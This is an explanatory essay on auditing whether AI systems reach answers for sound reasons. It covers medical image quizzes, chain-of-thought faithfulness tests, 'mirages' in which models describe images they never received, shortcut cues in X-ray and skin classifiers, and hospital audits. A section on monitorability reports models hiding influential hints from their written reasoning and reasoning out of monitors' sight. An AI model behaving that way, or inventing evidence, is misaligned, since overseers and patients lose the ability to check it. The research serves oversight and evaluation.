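An older medical study found the same mixture of right answers and bad reasons. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, on 207 multiple-choice picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4V got 81.6% right and physicians without reference material got 77.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who could look things up got 95.2%.

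The researchers asked GPT-4V to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, each judging questions from one specialty, rated every part. GPT-4V answered 169 questions correctly, but at least one part of the explanation was flawed in 60 of these (35.5%). The image description was flawed most often, in 27.2% of the correct answers, compared with 12.4% for the reasoning and 8.9% for the medical knowledge. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease.

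These physicians had the journal's official answer and explanation in front of them, which a doctor reviewing a new patient would not have. Judging the explanations was still difficult. A second physician also rated the image descriptions for 34 questions, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Across the nine specialties, the physicians who did best on the quizzes also tended to find the most flaws. This is weak evidence because each specialty had only one physician, but it suggests that finding flaws depends on the reviewer's skill and that some flaws went unnoticed.

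Jin and colleagues did not rate the physicians' reasoning, so the study cannot show whether 35.5% is worse than the human rate. The figure is also not an estimate for current systems, because GPT-4V is several generations old. The study does show that a model can score as well as physicians while misdescribing many of the images. Models have also written detailed explanations of medical images they were never given.

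### Testing whether a reason is faithful

All of this assumes that the stated reasons are related to how the models reached their answers. Beger and colleagues partly checked this by comparing each rule with the grid the model gave alongside it. For grids given as digits, the two matched in 98% of o3's cases, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. A match is most informative when the grid is wrong, because a rule written only to sound sensible would probably not reproduce the model's error. But a model could still find the grid in some other way and then write a rule to fit it.

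A single stated rule also doesn't reliably predict what the model will do next time. The researchers ran 48 test cases three times without Python. o3 was right every time or wrong every time on 81% of them, but its rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54%. The overall shares of each kind of rule stayed stable, so the findings describe how a model generally behaves, not a fixed method for each puzzle.

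A more direct test is to plant a cue and measure its influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again, adding a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is a randomly chosen option that the model did not pick the first time. If the model switches to C, they read its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer. If that text doesn't mention the professor, the model appears to have left out something that influenced its answer.

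*Thought Branches* (2025) notes that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) both found this kind of omission. Hints changed the models' answers even when the chain of thought never mentioned them. In such cases the written reasoning may look sensible, so a reader who didn't know about the hint would have no reason to suspect it.

The test needs a correction for chance, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose each question has four options, and a model changes its answer on 12% of questions when asked again with no hint. If those changes are spread evenly over the other three options, the model will switch to the hinted option on 4% of questions by chance. If it switches to that option on 20% of questions when the hint is present, about a fifth of those switches probably have nothing to do with the hint, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention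 the hint in those cases isn't omitting a reason for the switch.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint that affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that searching the text for a mention can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no influence. *Thought Branches* raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. It restarts the reasoning many times from different points to see how each sentence shifts the final answers.

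A doctor who hears that a colleague suspects pneumonia might likewise read each ambiguous sign as pneumonia. The doctor's notes could list every sign accurately and show how the diagnosis followed from them, but if they omitted the colleague's remark, a reader would not learn why the doctor read all the doubtful signs the same way. Whether such notes are faithful depends partly on the definition, but they are incomplete for a reviewer because knowing about the remark would help predict the next mistake.

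Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same after the second half of the reasoning is removed, the model did not need that half. Results from inserted mistakes are harder to interpret, since a model whose answer stays the same may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. *Lie to Me* also reports an earlier finding that models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than similar models without that training, though the study behind it used only one type of hint.

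None of these tests shows how a model treats cues it learned in training. A planted hint is in the text, so the model could mention it if its training favoured doing so. The scanner rule at hospital A is in an image classifier's internal settings, which a language model that writes the classifier's reports may be unable to access. Even when a single model does both the task and the explaining, it can describe one method of adding two numbers while using another. A good result on the hint test therefore gives some reassurance that a model will report hints, but much less that it will report shortcuts it learned in training.

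### When the model does not need to write its reasoning down

The best reason to expect a chain of thought to be faithful is that the model can't solve the problem without it. The written steps must then contribute to the answer, just as someone who can't multiply two long numbers mentally has to rely on what is on the paper. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than looking at its actions and outputs alone.

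Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve this way. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models the institute had tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. When a model can solve a problem without written working, the steps it writes down may have little to do with how it gets the answer.

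A second concern is whether models can control what their reasoning reveals. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that several leading models were surprisingly bad at this, which it considered good news for people who rely on reading the reasoning. In the open models it examined, control weakened with more training after the initial stage. But in a later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that control can increase with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and with training on text that other models wrote. They also found that models better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. They describe their measures of control and unwritten reasoning as imperfect, but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

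AISI reached a similar conclusion from testing models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. This work is mainly about catching AI agents that misbehave, but a doctor or lawyer who reads a model's reasoning depends on the same link between what the model writes and what it does. The weaker that link is, the less they can learn from reading the reasoning.

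### What a reviewer can do with a reason

An AI system can give a bad reason for a correct answer. A hospital that rejected every GPT-4V answer with a flawed explanation would have thrown out 60 of the 169 correct ones. But a bad reason is still a warning. Either it describes how the system reached its answer, in which case the system may be using a strategy that will fail on other cases, or it does not, and it cannot help anyone check the answer.

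The value of a good reason depends on whether it proves the answer by itself. A valid proof does, so it doesn't matter whether the system used it to reach the answer. A hazy patch on a scan only makes pneumonia more likely. A radiologist can confirm that the patch is there, but not that the system used it, and the hospital needs to know whether the system did if it relies on the explanation to predict how the system will assess other patients. The actual reasons also matter to someone like CK, the woman refused a phone contract, because a plausible account that the company wrote afterwards would not tell her how it had used her data.

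Language models learn from a lot of expert writing, so they can produce the reasons an expert would give even when something else led to the answer. Reviewers can't solve this by reading more carefully, but they can often test a prediction that the stated reason implies. If a puzzle rule depends on the order of the digits that stand for colours, renumbering the colours should change the answer. If a patch in the left lung led the system to diagnose pneumonia, covering the patch should make the system less confident.

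## Removing or changing what the AI sees

Covering the patch is a *counterfactual test*, in which the reviewer changes one feature of a case and checks whether the answer changes. The test doesn't depend on the system explaining its answers, so it also works on systems that give no explanations. The reviewer needs only access to the system and some cases to edit.

### How to find what an answer depends on

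A full test of a chest X-ray system has six steps:

1. Run the same unaltered scan several times to see how much the answer varies by itself.
2. Remove the evidence that ought to matter by blacking out the lungs, and run the scan again.
3. Restore the lungs and change one relevant feature, for example by replacing a diseased patch with healthy tissue.
4. Change something that ought not to matter, such as the lettering in the corner or the traces that a particular scanner leaves.
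5. As a control, make an equally large change somewhere arbitrary.
6. Repeat all this on many scans, because any one scan may be unusual.

At hospital A, these steps would distinguish between the two systems that had the same accuracy. The table shows what should happen to a portable scan of an ill patient.

| Change to the scan | System that reads tissue | System that relies on scanner type |
|---|---|---|
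| Black out the lungs | Loses confidence | Still reports disease |
| Replace diseased tissue with healthy tissue | Switches to healthy | Still reports disease |
| Give the scan the look of a fixed scanner | Still reports disease | Switches to healthy |
| Alter an arbitrary patch | Still reports disease | Still reports disease |

If a system still reports disease when a black rectangle covers the lungs, its answer must have come from something else. A changed answer is weaker evidence that the system relies on the lungs, because it may have reacted to the rectangle rather than to the loss of the lungs.

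An unchanged answer can also mislead when a system uses two cues and either is enough. Suppose a third system reports disease if it finds either diseased tissue or signs that the image came from a portable scanner. If a reviewer disguised only the signs of the scanner in an ill patient's image, the system would still report disease, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that it ignored the scanner. Blacking out only the lungs would reveal the mistake, because the system would still report disease. Reviewers therefore need to remove each cue separately and then both together.

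Swapping features that should make no difference also works as a test outside medicine. For instance, researchers test chess engines by giving them two equivalent versions of a position.

### Questions with no image

Many newer systems take an image and a written question together, so a reviewer can remove the evidence by leaving the image out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories ranging from brain scans to street scenes, and sent them with no pictures to leading models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, every model answered more than 60% of the questions as if it could see a picture, without expressing any doubt. The researchers call this a *mirage*.

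The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate. When asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Developers often try to improve accuracy by instructing models to base all statements on the visual evidence, but adding this instruction made mirages more common in nearly every model.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Its answers named diseases far more often than normal findings, and the common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompts falsely stated that the message had one attachment, which made them more misleading than a plain question, but hospital software could easily send the same prompt if an upload failed. Consumer chat apps reported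 more often that they had no image, until the researchers added a similar statement about an attachment.

### How much of a score survives without images

The second part of the study used six *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Three were medical and three general. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on each benchmark with the images and again without them, and calculated a *mirage score*:

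mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

The study gives enough detail to work out the mirage score for three models on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or about 71%.

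Part of that is luck, since guessing among five options would get about 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies gives 23.8 ÷ 41.5, or 57%, which is a fairer estimate of how much of GPT-5.1's above-chance accuracy remained without images. The correction matters even more for yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 75% with images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 67%.

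| MicroVQA | Right without images | Right with images | Mirage score | Score after subtracting guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model with images and the least accurate without them. Its figures conflict with one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images was always greater than the improvement from adding them. On MicroVQA, adding images raised its accuracy by 36.7 points, from 32.1% without them. The same conflict appears on one of the other medical benchmarks. These figures come from a later part of the study and may reflect a separate run, but they suggest the claim is too strong.

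Test designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse under this instruction than when they left the image out without saying so. On one general benchmark, the model scored higher without the instruction in 23 of 30 subject areas and lower in five. The researchers suggest that when a model behaves as if it can see the image, it draws on patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. The instruction also asked for a written reason, which could have affected the results. Either explanation is a reason for reviewers to also run the test without mentioning that the image is missing.

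### Whether the benchmark or the model is at fault

The clearest evidence against the benchmarks comes from a model that cannot process images. The researchers removed the X-rays from 100,000 questions in ReXVQA, the largest set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on the text. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat every leading model and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

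The model had learned a great deal about ReXVQA from its training questions. The test questions came from the same source, so any patterns in the wording or in the choice of wrong options would have carried over. Unlike the model, the radiologists had not studied 100,000 examples of the format. The result therefore shows that a high ReXVQA score is poor evidence that a system can read X-rays, but we can infer little from it about how well radiologists read them.

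A benchmark cannot explain the mirages, however. The 200 questions without pictures had no answer options and no score to gain, and the models could have answered that they had no image. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the two faults are connected. If a model can often predict the answer from the words alone during training, the training rewards it for doing so and weakens the incentive to use the image.

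B-Clean, their remedy for the benchmarks, runs every model without images, discards each question that at least one model got right, and compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. With three models, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA and about three-quarters of those in two other benchmarks.

Those percentages overstate how many questions were faulty. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so B-Clean would discard about half of a sound benchmark. The researchers warn that a high removal rate doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, and that scores on the remaining questions are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

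The cleaned results vary greatly between benchmarks. On the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 was right only 15.4% of the time with images, which is worse than guessing. The cleaning had removed every question it answered correctly from the text alone, so the text of many remaining questions probably misled it. The other two models scored 22% and 23%. Either the models could barely interpret the microscope images or the remaining questions were exceptionally hard, and testing microscopy experts on the same 240 questions would help tell which.

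On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, the three models still got 67% to 73% right after cleaning. None of them had answered any of the remaining questions correctly without the images, so the images must have helped. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images. A model may still use an image when it has one, even if it can answer from the text alone.

Using the text can also be legitimate, because a patient's age and symptoms are real evidence that a doctor would use too. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models on the January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in Spain, which were probably too recent for the models to have memorised. The odds of a correct answer on questions with images were 0.33 times those on other questions when the models received the image, and 0.11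 times when they did not. A model that gets 95% of the other questions right would therefore get about 86% of the image questions right with the image and 68% without it. The images helped, but the models could answer many of the questions without them.

Other researchers have tried to fix the models. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured mirage rates of 57% to 75% in 14 models. They cut the rate to 7.5% by adding a separate program that checks whether the image matches the question before releasing an answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead trains models to refuse to answer when the image is blank or wrong. The remaining errors occur mostly when a wrong image looks much like a valid one. A scan of the wrong patient's chest would be such a case, and it is more dangerous than a missing file because nobody is likely to notice the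 mistake.

### Changing the options and swapping the image

Removing the image shows what a model can do without it, but not how the model behaves when the image is present. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also tested smaller changes, starting with medical picture quizzes from two journals. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. The difference between the two drops reflects the questions as much as the model, since clinicians rated the *JAMA* set as mostly solvable from the text.

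The team then picked out 175 *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many just asked for the diagnosis. Without the image, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. An older model, GPT-4o, scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. Benchmarks count refusals as failures, though a doctor should want a system to refuse when the image is missing.

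Changing the answer options helped to show where GPT-5's extra points came from.

| Change to the 175 questions | GPT-5 without images | GPT-5 with images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Shuffle the options | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| Replace one wrong option with "Unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| Replace all four wrong options with ones from other questions | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Shuffling changed the results by only ten questions without images and eight with them, which could be chance. The last row is more informative. Without images, accuracy fell to chance level once the original wrong options were gone, so those options must have contained a clue. Test-writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right answer may be the one that has most in common with the others. Alternatively, GPT-5 may have seen the quiz during training and recognised it by its set of options. The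 experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Without an image, offering "Unknown" as an option raised GPT-5's accuracy by about five points, even though "Unknown" would have been the honest choice. This increase would be expected if the model ruled that option out, because guessing among four options instead of five raises the expected score from 20% to 25%.

In a final test on 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that made a formerly wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers conclude that the models rely on learned links between images and answers and don't properly combine the image with the text. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero. GPT-5 gave the answer that matched the new image about half the time, so the image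 often determined its choice. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

### Shortcuts in X-rays

The COVID-19 detectors mentioned earlier show how a reviewer can go from a suspicion to a specific cue. Developers had often taken all their positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. When DeGrave and colleagues did the same, their positive source had 408 X-rays, collected from scientific papers and websites, and their negative source had 112,120 from a single US hospital. A system could use any consistent difference between the sources, medical or not, to identify which patients had COVID-19. The resulting models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere.

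Heat maps suggested that the models were using the small letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, because the two sources used different styles of lettering. To check, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. In the example they report, the marker from the positive image multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 on the negative image by about a million. The opposite swap divided the odds on the positive image by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the marker on the negative image, and none did on the positive image.

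Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive source, also raised the odds sharply. Patient position was a usable cue in both of the study's datasets, so shortcuts may account for some of the performance that remained on outside images. The Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, reported that doctors had probably made little or no clinical use of such models, partly because they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

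Reviewers can also remove a cue without editing images, by choosing test cases in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). They trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays and measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a system scores a random patient with a fracture higher than a random patient without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

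Their network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Networks could also identify the scanner model from the X-ray almost perfectly, and could tell with an AUC of 0.79 whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. When the researchers tested the fracture network on patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex and other personal characteristics, its AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched hospital variables such as scanner and priority, it fell to 0.52. Most of the network's performance therefore came from facts about the patient and the hospital, and little came from the fracture itself.

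Such a network could still be right often enough to look useful, but a doctor who already knows those facts would count them twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a fracture, or odds of 1 to 9, and a priority order triples the odds. The doctor correctly estimates 3 to 9, or 25%. If the AI's positive result reflects only the priority order, but the doctor treats it as new evidence that triples the odds again, the estimate rises to 9 to 9, or 50%.

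In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans, which a knee cannot reveal. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans. If the researchers had chosen a plausible disease instead of beer, the AUC of 0.73 might have been mistaken for a discovery. The X-rays contained traces of other things associated with diet, such as the patient's sex and the clinic where the patient was examined. Blocking one such cue was not enough, because the network could learn another that it had previously ignored.

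### Using a generator to find the cues

A reviewer has to suspect a marker before swapping it. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used a method that doesn't require this in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They examined five systems that classify photographs of skin as showing either melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or something harmless that resembles it. Two of the systems were smartphone apps for the public.

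For each system, the researchers trained a second network, a *generator*, to alter photographs so that the system's score rose or fell while the picture stayed realistic and close to the original. From one photograph, the generator produced two *counterfactual images*, one that the system classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The researchers adjusted the method so that the generator would avoid changes that had no effect on the score. The differences between the two images therefore indicate what the system responds to.

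Two dermatologists then separately examined thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which system or score went with each image. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described in their own words how the two differed. If the malignant version repeatedly had darker pigment, the researchers inferred that dark pigment raised that system's score.

| Cue | Effect on the systems | Medical standing |
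|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the spot | Towards malignant, with one exception | Sound |
| Irregular pigment pattern, or more colours | Usually towards malignant | Sound |
| Blue-white veil over the spot | Towards malignant, mainly in one system | Sound |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | Either way, depending on the system | Debatable, as they may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair on nearby skin | Usually benign in magnified images, sometimes malignant in ordinary photographs | Doubtful, though it may reveal the part of the body |
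| Pinker image | Either way, depending on the system | Almost certainly an effect of lighting or camera |

Darker pigment was the most common difference for every system. The exception in the table was ModelDerm, which treated dark pigment as a benign sign in magnified images, a type of image it was not trained on. All five systems used some signs that dermatologists use and others that dermatologists would not.

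Hair and brown spots are hard to judge as cues. Sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma, so brown spots could be a valid cue that the guidelines omit. The link between hair and melanoma could be an accident of the training data. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the senior researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a system might associate the two if many of the melanomas it learned from were on hairy skin.

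To check the finding about colour, the researchers digitally shifted the tint of 20,260 images and changed nothing else. Pinker images made one system's predictions more benign and another's more malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. A real sign of cancer should shift both systems' predictions in the same direction. The researchers could not check most other cues this way because no available tool could reliably add or remove, for example, an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else.

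A heat map would probably have missed the tint, which covers the whole picture. Su-In Lee, who co-led the work, similarly notes in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* that the relevant features of skin often overlap and differ in texture or tone.

The study also compared each system's judgements of the image pairs with the dermatologists'. The app Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most closely, but other systems were better at telling melanoma from harmless spots.

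### Irrelevant cues in court cases

Models that predict court rulings can use shortcuts too. One common task is to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights will find that a country violated someone's rights. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases Towards Better Alignment with Experts* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that models can rely on details that help predict the ruling but have no legal bearing on it, such as which country the complaint is against.

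Suppose the court found violations in 90% of past cases against one country and 50% of those against another. A model could predict a violation in every case against the first country without using any information about what happened to the applicant. It would be right in 90% of those cases, but wrong in every case in which the court found no violation.

A test that swaps the countries' names is hard to design because a judgment also mentions cities, courts and national laws. Changing only the name would produce an impossible case, and changing everything might alter facts that matter. Santosh and colleagues instead changed how the model was trained, using a method called *adversarial training*. With help from a legal expert, they identified the irrelevant details. They then trained a second network to detect those details in the first network's internal summary of each case, and trained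 the first network to predict the ruling while making the second one fail. The passages that the resulting models relied on matched the ones legal experts had marked as relevant more closely than did the passages used by models trained only to predict the ruling.

Agreement with experts is a human-style check, but it is more reasonable here than in medicine, because the law determines what may count towards a ruling, while a cue that no doctor knows about may still be a true sign of disease. Even so, it is not always clear whether a cue is legally relevant. The country's name, for example, may stand for a prison system that the court has repeatedly found to be overcrowded. The court also finalises its statement of the facts when it already knows the outcome, so the wording may reveal the ruling even if the country is removed.

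### Unrealistic changes and untested features

An altered case may be unlike anything the system will encounter in use. Blacking out the lungs creates an image no scanner would produce, so the system's answer may reveal little about how it reads real scans. Generators reduce this problem. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) describes one that adds signs of disease to a photograph of a healthy retina while preserving the patient's blood vessels, and specialists judged the results realistic. But a realistic alteration can still change two things at once. In the skin study, the malignant images often had darker skin around the spot, and the researchers could not tell whether the systems were responding to the patient's skin colour or to dim lighting. Either would be a concern, since many cameras are designed to reproduce light skin more accurately.

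Tests on written cases have similar problems. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of such tests, warns that the test data can differ from routine patient records in structure and completeness. A model might handle a tidy paragraph with one altered symptom but fail on a real record with missing results and repeated notes.

Reviewers who make the changes by hand can test only the features they think of, and at hospital A they might never think of the scanner. A generator can find features that nobody suggested, but only if they appear often enough in the images it learned from, and a person still has to notice and name them. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that the dermatologists' habits may have kept them from noticing patterns that only the AI used. For example, a scanner can leave noise too faint for anyone to see, and if a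 generator reproduced that noise in its altered images, two dermatologists comparing them would miss it.

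## Auditing errors by subgroup and at a new site

A reviewer who doesn't know which features a system uses can collect its mistakes and look for what they have in common. At hospital A, the system that relies on scanner type makes 50 errors in 1,000 patients. Its 25 false alarms are all healthy people scanned on portable machines, and its 25 misses are all ill people scanned on fixed ones. A radiologist who reviewed those 50 images could notice the pattern without having suspected the scanner.

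A table of accuracy by group would not have helped, even if it had grouped patients by scanner. The system is right about 475 of the 500 patients in each scanner group, so its accuracy is 95% for both portable and fixed scans. But, as at hospital B, its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity zero on portable scans, while on fixed scans its sensitivity is zero and its specificity 100%. Reviewers therefore need both sensitivity and specificity for every group.

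### The steps of a medical audit

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) describe an audit procedure for hospitals and developers. They expect AI systems to make different errors from humans, even when both make the same number. In medical imaging, they write, 60–70% of human errors are failures of perception, such as when a reader finds one abnormality, stops searching and misses a second. An AI system does not stop searching after its first finding, so its errors probably have other causes.

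The audit has six main steps:

1. **Scope.** The auditor writes down what the system is for, what benefit it should bring, and which outcomes are so bad that they should never happen.
2. **Mapping.** The auditor traces a patient's path before and after the AI's answer, and gathers the test data, earlier evaluations and access to the system. The ability to submit new cases is usually enough, without the code.
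3. **Failure mode and effects analysis.** The auditor lists what could go wrong and ranks the risks, a method borrowed from engineering.
4. **Planned subgroups.** The auditor measures performance in groups chosen in advance, such as age bands or types of fracture.
5. **Exploratory review of errors.** Someone with clinical knowledge reads the errors, looks for patterns, and labels any new group throughout the test data so that the auditor can measure it too.
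6. **Decision.** The hospital or developer keeps the system, changes it, restricts its use or withdraws it.

The ranking in the third step combines scores for how severe a failure would be, how often it would happen and how likely staff would be to catch it. Engineers usually multiply the scores. A missed fracture that scores 4 for severity and 2 for frequency gets 8, which ranks it above a false alarm that scores 2 and 3 and gets 6. Liu and colleagues warn that these results only rank risks and do not measure safety. In the hip fracture audit described below, the auditors left out the third score because staff could not easily have detected most failures.

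Liu and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the system clearly reached it by a flawed process, because the same process is likely to fail later. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems that make a series of clinical decisions. Its audit rates each decision for potential harm and clinical validity, using both the evidence available at the time and the patient's documented final diagnosis. The aim is to find unsafe steps that an acceptable final answer would hide.

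### A hip fracture model that outscored radiologists

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports such an audit of a network that detects hip fractures. Developers had trained the network on 45,786 X-ray images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The researchers compared it with five radiologists on 400 other hips, half of them fractured. The network's AUC, or chance of scoring a random fractured hip above a random healthy one, was 0.994, and the radiologists' combined AUC was 0.969.

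The scoring favoured the network somewhat. Radiologists could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging", which the researchers counted as no fracture in the main analysis. When they counted those answers as fractures instead, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

At its operating point, a score of 0.62 out of 1, the network missed nine of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 2.5%. The table shows some of the planned subgroups.

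| Group | Cases | Network's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 240 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| Men | 160 | 0.996 | 0.979 |
| Over 80 years old | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Moderately displaced fractures | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

The researchers saw nothing obviously wrong here. The network did slightly worse on the oldest patients, but so did the radiologists.

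A radiologist then reviewed the network's errors and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The team rechecked all 400 images and found six hips with severe deformity or Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone. The network was wrong on three of the six. Judging by the study's counts, these errors were two missed fractures and the test's only false alarm.

The network had also missed a badly displaced fracture, which people would consider a simple case. The network's AUC for moderately and severely displaced fractures was still 1.000, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The missed fracture could have scored higher than nearly every healthy hip and still have fallen below 0.62.

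In heat maps, the network seemed to focus on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, part of a curve called Shenton's line that radiologists also check. In the missed case, the displaced pieces happened to form a plausible unbroken curve, which may explain the error. The researchers caution that little can be learned from one error. A counterfactual test could check this explanation by shifting the pieces in the image until the curve breaks and seeing whether the score rises.

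This kind of review depends heavily on who reads the errors. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for it, modelled on the meetings where doctors discuss deaths and complications. Reviewers record separately what triggered a failure, how it happened, what it did to the patient's care and what should change. In a trial, two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, but the trial used only five illustrative cases.

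### What three errors in six can show

Three errors in six cases is a rate of 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. If the true rate were below 12%, three or more errors would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above 88%, three or fewer would be just as rare.

Even six cases can provide some evidence. If the network's ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 hips, the chance of three or more landing in a particular group of six would have been about 1 in 4,600. That figure overstates the evidence, because the radiologist picked the group after seeing the errors and could have noticed many other patterns. With 100 equally unlikely patterns to notice, the chance of finding at least one would be up to about 2%.

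Oakden-Rayner and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that an audit is meant to find possible sources of failure, not to show a statistically robust effect. Liu and colleagues likewise say that subgroup findings need confirmation in a large enough sample.

A hospital may not need many cases to confirm a suspicion this strong. In a test on 20 more abnormal hips, the network would make three or more errors only about 1% of the time if its true error rate were 2.5%, but almost certainly if it were 50%.

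Showing that a group is safe takes far more cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, after *n* cases without an error. This is called the *rule of three*. For very small groups, the exact formula gives a somewhat lower figure.

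| Cases tested, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

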